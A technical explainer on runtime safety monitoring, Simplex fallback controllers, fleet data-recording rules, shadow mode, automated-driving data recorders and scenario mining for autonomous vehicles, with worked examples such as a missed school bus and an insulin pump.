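The monitor's formula and arithmetic are right, but it fails because it uses input from the same perception system that did not detect the bus. This weakness affects any rule about things the car has to recognise, and it is worst for the unknown unsafe scenarios that monitoring is supposed to expose.

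One remedy is a second source of facts. *Perception Simplex* (Bansal, Kim and colleagues, 2022) takes this approach, with the goal of collision avoidance that can be verified even when the main obstacle detection is faulty. A second obstacle detector would not be enough for the school bus, though. It could establish that something large is by the road, but the rule depends on what the object is and whether its lights are flashing. The bus may also be on the opposite side of the road, where the car would not hit it. A useful cross-check would need a separate classifier for the lights, a radio message from the bus, or a map of bus stops and their timetable.

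Each second source used to check the main perception system costs money, takes computing time and adds false alarms. Its benefit depends on how independent its errors are from the main system's. If the main system misses one bus in 1,000, the second source misses one in 100, and the misses are unrelated, both miss one bus in 100,000. But if a fifth of the main system's misses happen because low sun or dirt blinds both, they both miss about one in 5,000. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey of robot safety, warns that redundant parts may share software, communication links, calibration or power.

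An easier measure is to let the perception software output "unknown". *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes this, and that every perception output also include its uncertainty and the conditions under which it is reliable. The monitor could then treat a large, unidentified vehicle with flashing lights as a school bus. This helps when the network's uncertainty is high, but not when it classifies a school bus as a truck with high confidence.

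### Predicting a violation

By the time ρ becomes negative, the car has already broken the rule. A predictive monitor extends the measured path into the future and computes ρ for the whole path. Lindemann and colleagues do this with a neural network that predicts the system's next states, and they use conformal calibration to allow for its mistakes. On held-out runs, they record by how much the predicted robustness exceeded the actual value. From these overestimates they calculate a margin C, in the same way as the alarm thresholds described earlier. For a new run from the same conditions and an accepted error rate δ,

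P(ρ_actual ≥ ρ_predicted − C) ≥ 1 − δ

Suppose C is 1.8 m. If the monitor predicts a margin of 3 m, the lower bound is 1.2 m. If it predicts 1.5 m, the lower bound is −0.3 m, so it raises an alarm even though the predicted path satisfies the rule. The network predicts motion in general, so engineers can change the rule without retraining it.

This probability is an average over all runs. With δ = 5%, the bound could hold in 99% of runs on empty roads and in far fewer at busy junctions. Like the alarm thresholds, the bound also loses its guarantee when conditions shift. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) describes a way to handle moderate drift by widening the bounds according to how different the new conditions may be. Engineers have to set a limit on that difference in advance, and they can't determine mathematically whether next winter's conditions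 will stay within it.

Researchers at the University of Virginia and their partners developed a related method for systems that depend on human behaviour. *Predictive Monitoring with Logic-Calibrated Uncertainty for Cyber-Physical Systems* (Ma, Stankovic and colleagues, 2020) uses a network that predicts a range of values for each future moment instead of a single value. It distinguishes strong satisfaction, in which every path within the ranges keeps the rule, from weak satisfaction, in which at least one does. *Quantitative Predictive Monitoring and Control for Safe Human-Machine Interaction* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2024) also calculates the margin by which the rule is kept or broken, as an interval from the worst case to the best.

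The main example is an insulin pump for type 1 diabetes, with the rule that blood glucose must always stay above 70 mg/dL. If the predicted range is 60 to 80 mg/dL and later 40 to 65, the margins relative to 70 are [−10, +10] and [−30, −5]. Because the rule must hold at every moment, the overall margin takes the minimum at each end, which gives [−30, −5], so even the best case breaks the rule. The pump can then cut the background insulin dose to 80% if the worst case is a mild low, or to zero if the worst case is below 50 mg/dL. For predicted highs, it can raise the dose to 120% or 150%.

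Dong and colleagues tested the method on 30 virtual patients in a simulator that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts for pre-clinical experiments. The network used the previous 30 minutes to predict the next 30. Dong and colleagues compared the method's warnings with those of a monitor that checked only the average predicted path. They also compared its dosing over seven days with that of the simulator's standard controller.

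| Virtual patients | Average warning, average path only | Average warning, interval | Time in healthy range, standard controller | Time in healthy range, adapted doses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adults | 1.2 min | 23.0 min | 90.9% | 96.3% |
| Adolescents | 9.2 min | 23.1 min | 80.9% | 85.2% |
| Children | 10.6 min | 18.7 min | 63.6% | 74.8% |

Some of the extra warning time probably comes from reacting to the edge of a 95% range, which usually raises an alarm sooner than following the average. For adolescents, the earlier warnings were slightly less accurate, with an F1 score (which falls with both false alarms and missed violations) of 0.71 instead of 0.78. The number of dangerous episodes fell in all three groups, but with ten simulated patients in each, the fall was statistically significant only for adults.

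The glucose sensor measures the quantity in the safety rule, so the pump's monitor, unlike the car's at the school bus, doesn't depend on a neural network to recognise anything. The sensor can still be wrong, but engineers can check its readings against a blood sample.

### Handing control to a simple controller

When engineers cannot trust the main controller at all, they can have a fallback take over for as long as the danger lasts. The usual design is the Simplex architecture, which has a complex controller that performs well but that nobody has proved safe, a simple controller that engineers can analyse fully, and a checker that selects between them according to a switching condition. According to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), engineers first proposed it for trying out new controllers on safety-critical systems and updating controllers while the system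 runs. In Auto GCAS, a system that keeps aircraft from hitting the ground, the simple controller performs a manoeuvre that *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes as a predefined roll and pull.

The switch to the fallback has to happen before the system breaks its safety rule. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines admissible states as those that satisfy all the safety limits, and recoverable states as the admissible states from which the simple fallback controller can keep the system admissible forever. Some admissible states are not recoverable, because physical systems have inertia.

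Consider a car that approaches a stationary obstacle at speed v, with a gap d. The simple controller does nothing but brake, with deceleration b. Ignoring delays, the car stops after v²/(2b), so a state is recoverable only if

d ≥ v² / (2b)

At 100 km/h (27.8 m/s) with b = 6 m/s², this distance is 64 m. A car 40 m from the obstacle at this speed is in an admissible state because it has not hit anything, but it will hit the obstacle whatever the simple controller does.

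The checker also has to allow for what may happen before it looks again. Suppose that it runs every T seconds and that the complex controller can accelerate at up to a. In the worst case, the car covers vT + aT²/2 by the next check and has reached the speed v + aT. The complex controller may therefore stay in charge only if

d − (vT + aT²/2) ≥ (v + aT)² / (2b)

If this holds, the next state is recoverable no matter what the complex controller does. If the condition fails at the next check, the checker switches to the simple controller while the state is still recoverable, and the simple controller keeps it recoverable. Engineers can repeat this argument for every check to prove that the car never hits the obstacle, and they only need to know the complex controller's maximum acceleration.

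With T = 0.1 s and a = 3 m/s², the system has to switch at about 68 m. If it checked only every five seconds, it would have to switch at about 329 m, and the complex controller would seldom be in control in ordinary traffic.

The proof holds only if its numbers are correct. If ice reduces the braking deceleration to 2 m/s², the car needs 193 m to stop, and a checker that still uses 6 m/s² will switch far too late. If the perception software misses the obstacle, the checker has no value for d.

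Real systems have many more variables than d and v. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) calls the switching logic the key challenge in Simplex design. Engineers can work out a formula in advance, which is fast to evaluate but often triggers the switch earlier than necessary. Alternatively, the machine can compute which states it could reach next while it operates, which is more exact but takes more computing. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) describes designs that check each proposed sequence of commands as it arrives and use a stored safe sequence if the check takes too long.

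A related device, the shield, blocks individual actions without replacing the controller. In *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (2022), Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues distinguish shields that overwrite an unsafe action from shields that remove unsafe actions before the learned controller chooses. Both need a model of how the surroundings can behave. Some shields analyse this model during operation, with no limit on how long the analysis takes. Könighofer and colleagues consider these suitable only where the machine can wait safely for the result, as a warehouse robot often can but a car on a motorway cannot.

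### MOSAIC and the quality of the fallback

*Mosaic* (Xie, Song and colleagues, 2023) combined prediction and switching in an earlier experiment with three simulated systems: a car's adaptive cruise control, an engine's fuel control and a chemical reactor. The experiment used nine learned controllers, five trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error) and four by supervised learning.

For each controller, MOSAIC recorded 20,000 simulated runs. It compressed the system's state to three numbers, divided each number's range into ten intervals to form a grid, and counted how often the system moved from one cell to another. It marked a cell as unsafe if the STL robustness of any state in it was too low, and split cells that mixed safe and unsafe states. Every five seconds of simulated time, it used the resulting small probabilistic model to calculate the probability of reaching an unsafe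 cell within ten steps of the current one. If that probability exceeded 80%, a conventional controller took over.

The percentages below are shares of time steps, averaged over 100 random runs. "On target" means that the system also performed its task well, such as keeping the car close to its set speed.

| System and learned controller | Safe, alone | Safe, with MOSAIC | On target, alone | On target, with MOSAIC |
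|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control, reinforcement 1 | 98.8% | 98.8% | 29.3% | 31.3% |
| Cruise control, reinforcement 2 | 93.0% | 95.6% | 93.9% | 94.4% |
| Cruise control, reinforcement 3 | 85.4% | 92.4% | 94.2% | 96.1% |
| Cruise control, supervised 1 | 51.1% | 97.5% | 91.0% | 63.6% |
| Cruise control, supervised 2 | 53.1% | 97.3% | 81.6% | 69.2% |
| Fuel control, supervised 1 | 84.5% | 75.9% | 77.0% | 66.6% |
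| Fuel control, supervised 2 | 78.6% | 70.0% | 69.0% | 60.4% |
| Reactor, reinforcement 1 | 83.6% | 100% | 69.9% | 100% |
| Reactor, reinforcement 2 | 100% | 100% | 96.4% | 100% |

Safety improved for five controllers, stayed the same for two and fell for two. The largest gains, for the supervised cruise controllers, are less impressive than they look. With the first of these, the combined system behaved almost like the conventional cruise controller alone. The conventional controller was safe 97.4% of the time and on target 64.8% of the time, and MOSAIC's results were almost exactly the same.

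Fuel control got worse because its conventional controller was safe only 71.8% of the time, less than either network. MOSAIC's map classified states correctly in more than 99.9% of cases for fuel control, compared with 83% to 91% for cruise control, but even accurate monitoring does harm if the fallback is less safe than the controller it replaces.

MOSAIC also lacks the Simplex guarantee. Its condition is a probability estimated from simulations, which doesn't establish that the conventional controller can still recover the system when the switch happens.

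### Leaving the operational design domain

A system can also reach the edge of its ODD while still behaving correctly. For instance, the traffic jam can clear or the motorway can end while BMW's Personal Pilot L3 is driving. Engineers can write the ODD as another rule: the car must always be on a motorway, below 60 km/h, and with enough visibility.

The Simplex argument applies here too, because the car must begin to hand over while it is still inside the ODD. The conditions can be compared in seconds by dividing each margin by the rate at which it is shrinking. Suppose a car is travelling at 15 m/s and the permitted section ends in 450 m. Visibility is 160 m and falling by 6 m every second, and the minimum is 100 m. The car will reach the end of the section in 30 seconds, but visibility will fall to the minimum in ten. If a driver who has been reading needs ten seconds to take over, the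 car has to call the driver now.

Some conditions are easy to monitor. For example, a satellite position and a map show which road the car is on without using the camera network. Fog, ice and unmapped roadworks are harder because the car has to detect them, possibly with the sensors they impair. Zheng and colleagues note that no monitor can directly check properties that depend on hidden physical states or on the future. Tyre grip is an example, since a car often cannot measure how slippery the road is until it brakes.

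Where no driver is on board, a person in a control centre can help. Remote assistance suits questions that can wait, such as whether a police officer is waving the car through, but not emergencies, because a car at 50 km/h covers 14 m for every second of delay in the connection. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* points out that human intervention protects little when the alarm comes late or the operator lacks the information, time or authority to act. There may also be too few remote staff if a power cut disables traffic lights across a city and hundreds of cars request help at once. The car requests help only when its own software detects a difficulty, so if the software has mistaken a school bus for a truck, nobody in the control centre will see the image.

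### Fallbacks that create hazards

The Simplex proof assumes that the simple controller brings the system to a safe state. Braking to a halt does this for a car approaching an obstacle on an empty road, but on a busy motorway the stopped car becomes an obstacle itself. A driver behind at 100 km/h who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 106 m to stop. If fog triggered the fallback by cutting visibility to 60 m, that driver will see the stationary car too late to stop.

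*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* argues that no fallback response is safe in every situation, since stopping at once can be hazardous when a robot is balancing, carrying a load or in physical contact with someone. Similarly, stopping an insulin pump prevents dangerously low glucose, but the patient's glucose will rise if the pump stays off.

Engineers can design a gentler fallback than stopping in the lane, such as driving slowly to the hard shoulder or the next exit. But the car has to perceive traffic to cross lanes, and the alarm may have gone off because its perception is in doubt. Stopping in the lane requires the least working equipment but leaves the car in the worst place. A sensible design therefore includes several fallbacks, and the car selects one according to what still works. For example, it drives to the hard shoulder if only the map is out of date, and stops in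 its lane with hazard lights on if the cameras have failed.

False alarms add to the risk of using a fallback. In the earlier example of rare failures, a monitor raised 10,094 alarms, of which 95 were real. Suppose every alarm makes the vehicle stop in a live lane, one such stop in 1,000 leads to a crash, and one real failure in ten would have led to a crash without the stop. The stops then prevent about 9.5 crashes and cause about ten. These figures are invented, so a developer would need real ones to know whether a fallback helps. The crashes a fallback causes are easier to count than the ones it prevents.

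### Monitors written by foundation models

A car has to obey hundreds of traffic rules, and translating each one into a formula takes skilled work. Foundation models, the large general-purpose networks behind chatbots, can draft these formulas from the text of the rules. Zheng and colleagues propose using them this way in a research agenda that grew out of a seminar, on the condition that engineers don't have to rely on the model being right. The model generates a monitor, a separate tool checks it, and any counterexample goes back to the model for another attempt.

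A generated specification can be checked to confirm that it is well formed, that it uses its variables consistently, that some possible behaviour satisfies it, that engineers can trace it to a requirement, and that it agrees with the system's observed behaviour. If the requirement already exists as a formula, a tool can also check that the generated monitor program is equivalent to that formula.

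The weak point is translating the English rule into the first formula. Zheng and colleagues warn that a generated specification can be consistent and still fail to capture what people meant. For example, a model might translate the school-bus rule as "always, when the signals come on, the car is eventually stopped within 5 seconds". This formula would pass a check of its grammar and variables, and a car can satisfy it. But a car could also satisfy it by stopping for one second and then driving past the bus while the signals are still on.

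Engineers can catch this mistake by running the formula on short recorded or invented drives for which people have already decided the right answer. A drive in which the car stops but leaves too early would expose it. The check misses any mistake that none of the drives exposes, and if the same model writes both the formula and the drives, it may make the same mistake in both.

The monitor also needs facts that the car can observe within the available time. Zheng and colleagues want engineers to state which variables a monitor uses, how much history it keeps and how it handles uncertainty. Some thresholds have to come from tests, and Zheng and colleagues caution that this calibration does not provide a formal guarantee. Their agenda reports no experiment that measures how often generated monitors are right. Even a perfect monitor would rely on the car's list of detected objects, so it would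 not raise an alarm if the list recorded a school bus as a truck.

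## Deciding what to record and send back from the field

When a car misclassifies a school bus as a truck and drives past it, no monitor raises an alarm, but the car's cameras still film the bus. The developer will see those images only if the car stores them and sends them back, and it can send back very little of what its sensors produce. A recording rule is the condition that determines which moments the car keeps.

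### How much a fleet can send

Cameras produce most of the data. Stephan Heinrich of the carmaker Lucid Motors estimated in 2017 that one camera generates 500 to 3,500 Mbit/s, compared with 20 to 100 for a lidar and at most 15 for a radar. According to Siemens, he put the total at about 1.4 terabytes (TB) an hour for a car with little automation and 19 TB for a highly automated one. The table applies his estimates to cars that drive ten hours a day, assuming each can upload at a steady 20 Mbit/s over a mobile network.

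| | One car, per hour | One car, per day | 3,000 cars, per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw sensor data, lower estimate | 1.4 TB | 14 TB | 42,000 TB |
| Raw sensor data, higher estimate | 19 TB | 190 TB | 570,000 TB |
| Data the connection can send | 0.009 TB | 0.09 TB | 270 TB |

Even at the lower estimate, a car could upload only about 23 seconds of each hour's data, so one day's data would take about 156 days. Real connections also drop out, so *AVS* (2025), a paper on data storage in automated vehicles, calls continuous upload impractical. Robotaxis can upload by cable at their depot, but uploading the data from 3,000 of them within eight hours would require a connection of nearly 12 Tbit/s. Equinix, which sells faster connections, says in *A Driverless Future Depends on Data* (2020) that uploading data from just 30 test cars over the public internet takes 85 days.

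Published data rates deserve some caution. Aslam and colleagues give 33.3 GB per kilometre for their own research set-up, or about 1.7 TB an hour at 50 km/h, which fits the lower estimate. They also give 426 GB per kilometre for Waymo's cars at 24 km/h, or 10.2 TB an hour. That is exactly halfway between 1.4 and 19 TB, so it is probably an outside estimate and not a measurement by Waymo. Tuxera, a storage software company, made a similar calculation from a journalist's guess at the size of Waymo's fleet.

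Compression reduces the amount of data a car has to send. In 2021 Tesla described a training set of one million ten-second videos that took up 1.5 million GB, according to the newsletter Dynamically Typed. That is 1.5 GB per clip, less than half the lower raw estimate. A car with the connection in the table could send 60 such clips a day, or ten minutes of video out of ten hours. Data Center Frontier's *Rolling Zettabytes* cites a much higher forecast from AECC, an industry consortium, that cars will upload about 30% of their video.

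*From Big Data to Fast Data* (Reis, Henle and colleagues, 2026) argues for selecting clips on board the vehicle as it drives, instead of sending everything to a data centre and sorting it there. This reduces transmission and storage, and shortens the time between an event and its use in training. But if engineers later think of a new question, they can't search recordings that the cars have already deleted.

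### What sets off a recording

The useful part of a recording usually begins before the event that triggers it. A car therefore keeps roughly the last 30 seconds of data in memory, continuously overwriting the oldest, and copies it to permanent storage when an event matches a recording rule.

The simplest rules select data when a physical signal passes a threshold, such as when the car brakes hard or jolts in a way that indicates a collision. These rules need little computation and don't depend on the perception software, but they also select a lot of harmless braking and miss any dangerous moment in which the car moves smoothly.

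Human takeovers are another common trigger for recording. *Are All Data Necessary?* (2025) lists them with collisions and risky manoeuvres as the moments that industry usually selects. A takeover shows that the person wanted the vehicle to do something different, but the reason may just have been to leave at the next exit. Takeovers also miss problems that an inattentive driver doesn't notice, and they can't occur in a robotaxi with no driver.

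A runtime monitor's alarm can also start a recording. In the architecture that Aslam and colleagues tested, an alarm makes the car store the raw sensor data and the conflicting outputs of its perception models, so the car does not record events that the monitor misses.

Developers can also query the fleet for a specific object or event. Arrow's *Autonomous vehicle training & Tesla's data engine explained* describes how a bicycle mounted on a car confused Tesla's software. Tesla queried its fleet for other scenes with a bicycle on or near a car, and staff labelled the results for retraining. According to *How Tesla Continuously and Automatically Improves Autopilot and Full Self-Driving Capability*, a second-hand account, a small classifier uses the numbers that the driving network has already computed, and the car uploads the scene if its score passes a threshold.

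Other companies also describe similar systems. MongoDB, a database company, describes one that sends data "campaigns" to selected groups of cars and records which cars accepted them. Niu and Gaikaiwari's *Systems and techniques for prioritizing collection and offload of autonomous vehicle data* (2025), a patent that GM's robotaxi company Cruise filed in 2023, claims a vehicle that receives its recording rules from a fleet management system. The patent doesn't establish that Cruise used the design. *A Domain-Specific Language for LLM-Driven Trigger Generation in Multimodal Data Collection* (2026) proposes that a language model translate a plain-English request into a rule in a restricted format that software can check. Separately written rules running side by side can miss events or record them twice, according to the paper.

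Queries work well for collecting more examples of a known problem, but someone has to think of the problem first, and the on-board classifier has to recognise the object. A search for school buses could miss the buses that the network misclassifies as trucks. A search for any large vehicle with flashing lights would be less likely to miss them, but it would return more irrelevant clips.

All these rules evaluate each moment on its own. Reis and colleagues distinguish them from rules that compare each moment with the existing data set, which give the first bicycle on a roof rack a higher score than the thousandth. Such rules reduce repetition, but they require the car to have an up-to-date summary of the data the developer already has.

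### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, a car runs software without letting it act. Tesla told the California Department of Motor Vehicles that it was testing its technology this way in hundreds of thousands of customers' cars, in a letter about the year to December 2017 quoted by Automotive Testing Technology International. Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's AI work, explained the method to investors in 2019. *Sure about that?*, a thread on a Tesla owners' forum, summarises his example of a network that predicts when another car will cut in. The cycle goes roughly like this:

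1. Tesla sends the new network to customers' cars. It processes the live camera images, but its output does not reach the steering or brakes.
2. The network predicts that a car on the right will move into the lane ahead.
3. About three seconds later, another program checks whether that car is now in front.
4. If it is, the prediction counts as a success. If not, it counts as a failure, and the car can save the clip.
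5. Engineers label the clips, retrain the network and send the new version out in shadow mode.

The training set that Tesla described in 2021 had gone through this loop seven times.

Shadow mode suits predictions of what another car will do, because the network running in shadow mode has no influence on that car. Whatever the car does is the correct answer, and nobody has to label it. Plans are harder to judge, because a difference between the model's planned path and what the driver did doesn't show which was right. *Are All Data Necessary?* describes Tesla's shadow mode as storing scenes with such differences.

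The recording also doesn't show what would have happened if the shadow software had been driving. Suppose a driver slows down for a car joining from a slip road, while the software would have kept its speed. The recording shows the other car merging safely into the gap. If the software had been driving, the other driver might have waited, sped up or hit the car. Every image after the driver brakes depends on that choice, so the recording contains no evidence about the alternative. Engineers can simulate it, but the result depends on how they expect the other driver to react.

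Shadow mode hides small errors for the same reason. If the software were in control at 20 m/s and steered half a degree off course without correcting itself, the car would be almost 0.9 m off its path after five seconds. In shadow mode, the human keeps the car in the middle of the lane, so the error never builds up.

Shadow mode can still catch the school-bus mistake, which most of the other rules miss. If the driver stops for the bus and the software plans to continue, the two disagree, however confident the software is. This works only if the driver reacts correctly. In a driverless car, the software can only be compared with other software, which may have learned from much of the same data and make the same mistake.

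### Smooth violations and random samples

Many recording rules save data after signs of discomfort or surprise, such as hard braking, a takeover or an alarm. For example, a driverless fleet might encounter 100,000 stopped school buses in a year, and its rules might save 90% of the encounters that involve hard braking.

| What the car does | Encounters | Recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Stops correctly and gently | 97,000 | 0 |
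| Stops correctly but brakes hard | 2,000 | 1,800 |
| Starts to pass illegally, then brakes hard | 200 | 180 |
| Passes illegally and smoothly | 800 | 0 |

The developer receives 1,980 clips, of which 180, or 9%, show a violation. The true rate is 1%, so violations are overrepresented in the clips. The clips also omit about four fifths of all violations. If engineers fix whatever caused the abrupt violations, recorded violations fall to zero, but 800 of the original 1,000 continue. Collecting more data under the same rules would not reveal them, and any estimate of the remaining risk based on that data would leave them out.

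A random sample would include the smooth violations. If the cars saved one encounter in 100 regardless of how they behaved, the developer would get 1,000 clips, of which about ten would show violations, eight of them smooth. Multiplying those ten by 100 gives an estimate of 1,000 violations. The estimate is rough because it is based on only ten cases (the 95% confidence interval runs from about 480 to 1,830).

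The car must not use its own perception to choose the sample. If it samples only from the buses it has detected, a bus that it misclassified as a truck can never be selected. It could instead choose clips by time alone, but rare events then require a very large number of clips. If one ten-second clip in 10,000 contains a stopped school bus, the developer needs ten million clips to get 1,000 encounters. At 60 clips per car per day, 3,000 cars would need about eight weeks to upload them and could upload nothing else in that time.

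Sampling more often near schools at the start and end of the school day would cut the cost. The developer then has to weight each case by how likely the car was to record it:

N = Σᵢ 1/pᵢ

N is the estimated number of violations in the fleet, the sum runs over the violations found in the sample, and pᵢ is the probability that the car would record moment i. A violation recorded at a 1% sampling rate counts as 100, and one recorded at 0.01% counts as 10,000. The formula works only if every moment has some chance of being in the sample. Under the rules in the table, smooth violations have no chance of being recorded, so the estimate leaves them out regardless of the weighting.

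Random clips catch few rare failures, so they can't replace the other recording rules. They also have no alarm or takeover to mark the problem, so a person or a more powerful program has to notice that the car should have stopped.

### The recorder required for automated vehicles

Developers set most recording rules, but regulators require some records. An event data recorder (EDR) saves a short record around a crash. For automated vehicles, UN negotiators have drafted requirements for a second device, the data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD). These requirements are in draft Regulation No. 185, which the United Nations (2026) sent to governments on 30 July 2026. The regulation will be adopted unless more than a fifth of the participating countries object within six months, so it cannot take effect before late January 2027.

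The DSSAD keeps two kinds of record, according to the *DSSAD guidance document* on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules. One is a timestamped log of events, such as someone switching the system on or off, the car leaving its operational design domain, or the car beginning a fallback. The other is a continuous record of the car's motion and sensor information around a triggering event such as a collision. A correction proposed in April 2026, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), would require camera images from seven seconds before the event to seven seconds after it. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the responsible UN working party later adopted revised amendments to the draft.

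TRL, a British transport research organisation, expects these records to help investigators determine whether the system or the human was in control and whether the fallback followed the right procedure. The log of braking, lights and signals can also show how the car responded to other road users.

Near misses are more contentious. OICA and CLEPA, the associations of international carmakers and European suppliers, object to using sudden deceleration as a trigger for heavy vehicles in *Time-series data-recording triggers for heavy vehicles* (2026). They consider it too sensitive for continuous records that have to be stored for several months. A stricter trigger saves memory but leaves out emergencies that ended without contact. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a trigger based on time to collision, which is the gap to an obstacle divided by the closing speed (listed in GlobalAutoRegs'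 *WP.29 Regulatory Project*). For example, a car 20 m from an obstacle and closing at 10 m/s has two seconds left. This trigger could capture near misses, as long as the car has detected the obstacle.

None of these triggers would capture a car that smoothly passes a school bus when it should have stopped. The log would show only that the system was on. If something else triggered a recording, the images and speeds would show the bus and that the car didn't stop, but not why the software didn't stop it. To find out why, engineers need the list of detected objects and ideally the network's internal values. They can try to reproduce the error by running the same software version on the saved images, but compression or a missing camera view may change the result.

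### Privacy and control of the data

The EU's rules for event data recorders (EDRs), published on EUR-Lex, leave out the vehicle identification number, the location, information about the driver, and the date and time. A 2026 amendment to the UN's recorder rules, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a Supplement 1 to the 02 series of amendments* (2026), has similar exclusions, which cover information about any user, including in vehicles that can drive themselves. These exclusions mean that nobody can use the recorder to reconstruct a person's movements. They also limit safety research, because without a place and time engineers can't check whether low sun or roadworks contributed, or discover that ten cars braked at the same sign. The American carmakers' association AAPC argued in April 2026 that the EDR was never meant as a research tool, according to GlobalAutoRegs.

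Privacy is a harder problem for fleet video, because the cameras film pedestrians who haven't consented, and a series of locations can reveal where a passenger lives or which clinic they visit. Developers can blur faces and delete locations, but a blurred face no longer shows whether a pedestrian was looking at the car. Random sampling intrudes further on privacy because it deliberately keeps video of people when nothing has happened. Keeping a small sample for a short time limits the intrusion but makes rare failures harder to measure.

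The developer usually decides what the fleet records and who sees it. This makes sense because the developer knows the software and can act on a failure quickly, and because wide access would expose trade secrets and the people in the videos. But the developer also benefits when its cars appear safe, and outsiders who receive only selected clips can't tell what the developer left out.

The DSSAD provisions deal with part of this. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* says that the data must be retrievable through a publicly standardised interface, whether stored in the car or elsewhere. Users must also be able to see in the car when the system was switched on and off, although data protection rules restrict access to the exact times. These provisions cover the recorder's data but not the developer's much larger collection of fleet clips. An auditor could check that collection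 without copying it, by inspecting the recording rules and reviewing a random sample on the developer's premises.

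## Finding new failure scenarios in field data

Engineers use field recordings for three tasks. Sometimes they know the scenario, such as a car driving past a stopped school bus, and want more cases of it. Sometimes they know only the error, such as software that classifies buses as trucks, and want to find the conditions in which it often occurs. The hardest task is finding a scenario that nobody has described, because engineers don't know what to search for.

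### Searching for a known scenario

Scenario mining can be as simple as running a query on the recorded object lists. For the school bus, an engineer might search for every clip in which a bus stands still for at least three seconds and the car passes within 5 m of it without slowing below 2 m/s. Anyone can see why the query returned a clip. But the query will miss a bus that the car passes at 5.5 m and, like a query to the fleet, any bus that the software recorded as a truck. The developer can reduce such misclassifications by first reprocessing the recordings with a perception model that is more accurate but too slow for a car to run while driving.

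With language-based mining, the engineer describes the scenario in a sentence instead. *RefAV* (Davidson, Ramanan and Peri, 2025) presents a public test of this approach, built from Argoverse 2, a collection of 1,000 driving recordings of 15 to 20 seconds each. Given a query such as a vehicle turning left across the car's path in the rain, a method must determine whether the scenario occurs in a recording, when it starts and ends, and which road users are involved.

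Their own method, RefProg, gives a language model a list of 28 simple functions, such as "turning", "accelerating" and "changing lanes". The model combines them into a short program. For "cars accelerating while changing lanes", the program takes all the cars, keeps those changing lanes, and then keeps those that are also accelerating. The program runs on tracks, the paths of road users over time, which a separate perception model produces.

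The main score, HOTA-Temporal, is

HOTA = average over α of √(DetA_α · AssA_α)

DetA measures how well the method picked the right objects at the right moments. AssA measures how well it followed each object without confusing it with another. α sets how closely the positions must match. A method with 81% on one measure and 25% on the other scores 45, below their average of 53. The test also uses balanced accuracy, as in the robot experiments, but here the two classes are matching and non-matching moments, and guessing gives 50%.

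| Method | Tracks | HOTA-Temporal | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every object of the class named in the query | Predicted | 19.2 | 55.0% |
| Compare each object's image with the query | Predicted | 17.2 | 51.1% |
| RefProg | Predicted | 50.1 | 74.6% |
| RefProg | Annotated | 64.8 | 80.7% |
| Winner of the 2025 challenge | Predicted | 53.4 | 76.6% |

RefProg loses about 35 points even with annotated tracks, so much of the difficulty lies in translating the sentence. The comparison also somewhat favours RefProg, because Davidson and colleagues created most of the 10,000 queries by having a language model combine the same 28 functions into programs and describe the results in English. When they checked these by hand, they found two common mistakes. The model sometimes reversed a relationship, so that "bicycles in front of the car" became a car in front of bicycles. It also left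 out conditions, such as when it checked the direction of bicycles riding against traffic but not which side of the road they were on.

The winner of the 2026 challenge scored only 38.5, according to *Claude Code-Driving Scenario Mining for the Argoverse 2 Challenge* (Deng, Xue and colleagues, 2026). RefProg scored 26.3 in the same table, about half its score in the original paper, so the low winning score doesn't mean that the methods got worse. Neither score can be compared with the 2025 results, but the winner led RefProg by 12 points in 2026, compared with about three the year before.

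AutoMine, described in *AutoMine Solution for AV2 2026 Scenario Mining Challenge* (Cao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), placed third with a score of 36.4. On the validation data, the largest gain, 7.4 points, came from better functions. Some judged motion over several frames instead of one, and others used a vision-language model to check things that tracks don't show, such as traffic lights and road surfaces. Another 2.5 points came from running each program on real recordings and giving the language model a summary of the results. For example, if a program returned nothing, a threshold was probably too strict.

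Deng and colleagues, who came eleventh, added a vision-language model that checks results against the images and discards any it can't confirm. This can remove false results but can't recover missed ones, and they don't report how their system performs without this check.

These scores are low for searching a fleet's data. The best balanced accuracy for whole recordings in the 2026 table is about 81%. If a method found 81% of the recordings that contain a scenario and rejected 81% of the rest, a search of a million recordings with 100 true cases would return 81 true cases and about 190,000 false ones. Davidson and colleagues also consider RefProg too slow for real-world use, even though Argoverse 2 contains only about 4.2 hours of driving.

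A ranked list would let people review the most likely clips first and stop when the results become poor. NVIDIA's *AV Causal Scenario Retrieval Challenge* tests this kind of ranking with about 2,000 queries on more than 600 videos. If five videos match a query, the main score is the share of those five that appear in the first five results. NVIDIA plans to release the final results on 29 November 2026.

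### Finding groups of cases with frequent errors

A detector that is right 98% of the time overall may be wrong far more often in a particular circumstance. Slice discovery looks for groups of cases, called slices, where errors are more common, and people don't have to name the circumstance in advance. It needs to know the right answer for each case it uses, so people or a more accurate model must first label the recordings.

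The first step is to turn each case into an embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network computes so that similar images get similar numbers. A clustering program then groups the cases by content and error together. One way is to assign each case i to the group k with the smallest value of

‖zᵢ − cₖ‖² + λ(eᵢ − rₖ)²

Here zᵢ is the embedding, cₖ is the centre of the group, eᵢ is 1 for an error and 0 for a correct answer, and rₖ is the group's error rate. If λ is 0, the errors don't affect the grouping, and the program may put the difficult buses in the same group as the easy ones. If λ is very large, the program puts all the errors together even if they have nothing else in common.

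Next, a person or a language model looks at the group and names it, for example "school buses seen from behind in low sun". The name has to be precise enough for someone to decide whether a new clip belongs without knowing whether the software got it wrong. Otherwise, people can easily exclude clips the software handled correctly and make the pattern look stronger than it is.

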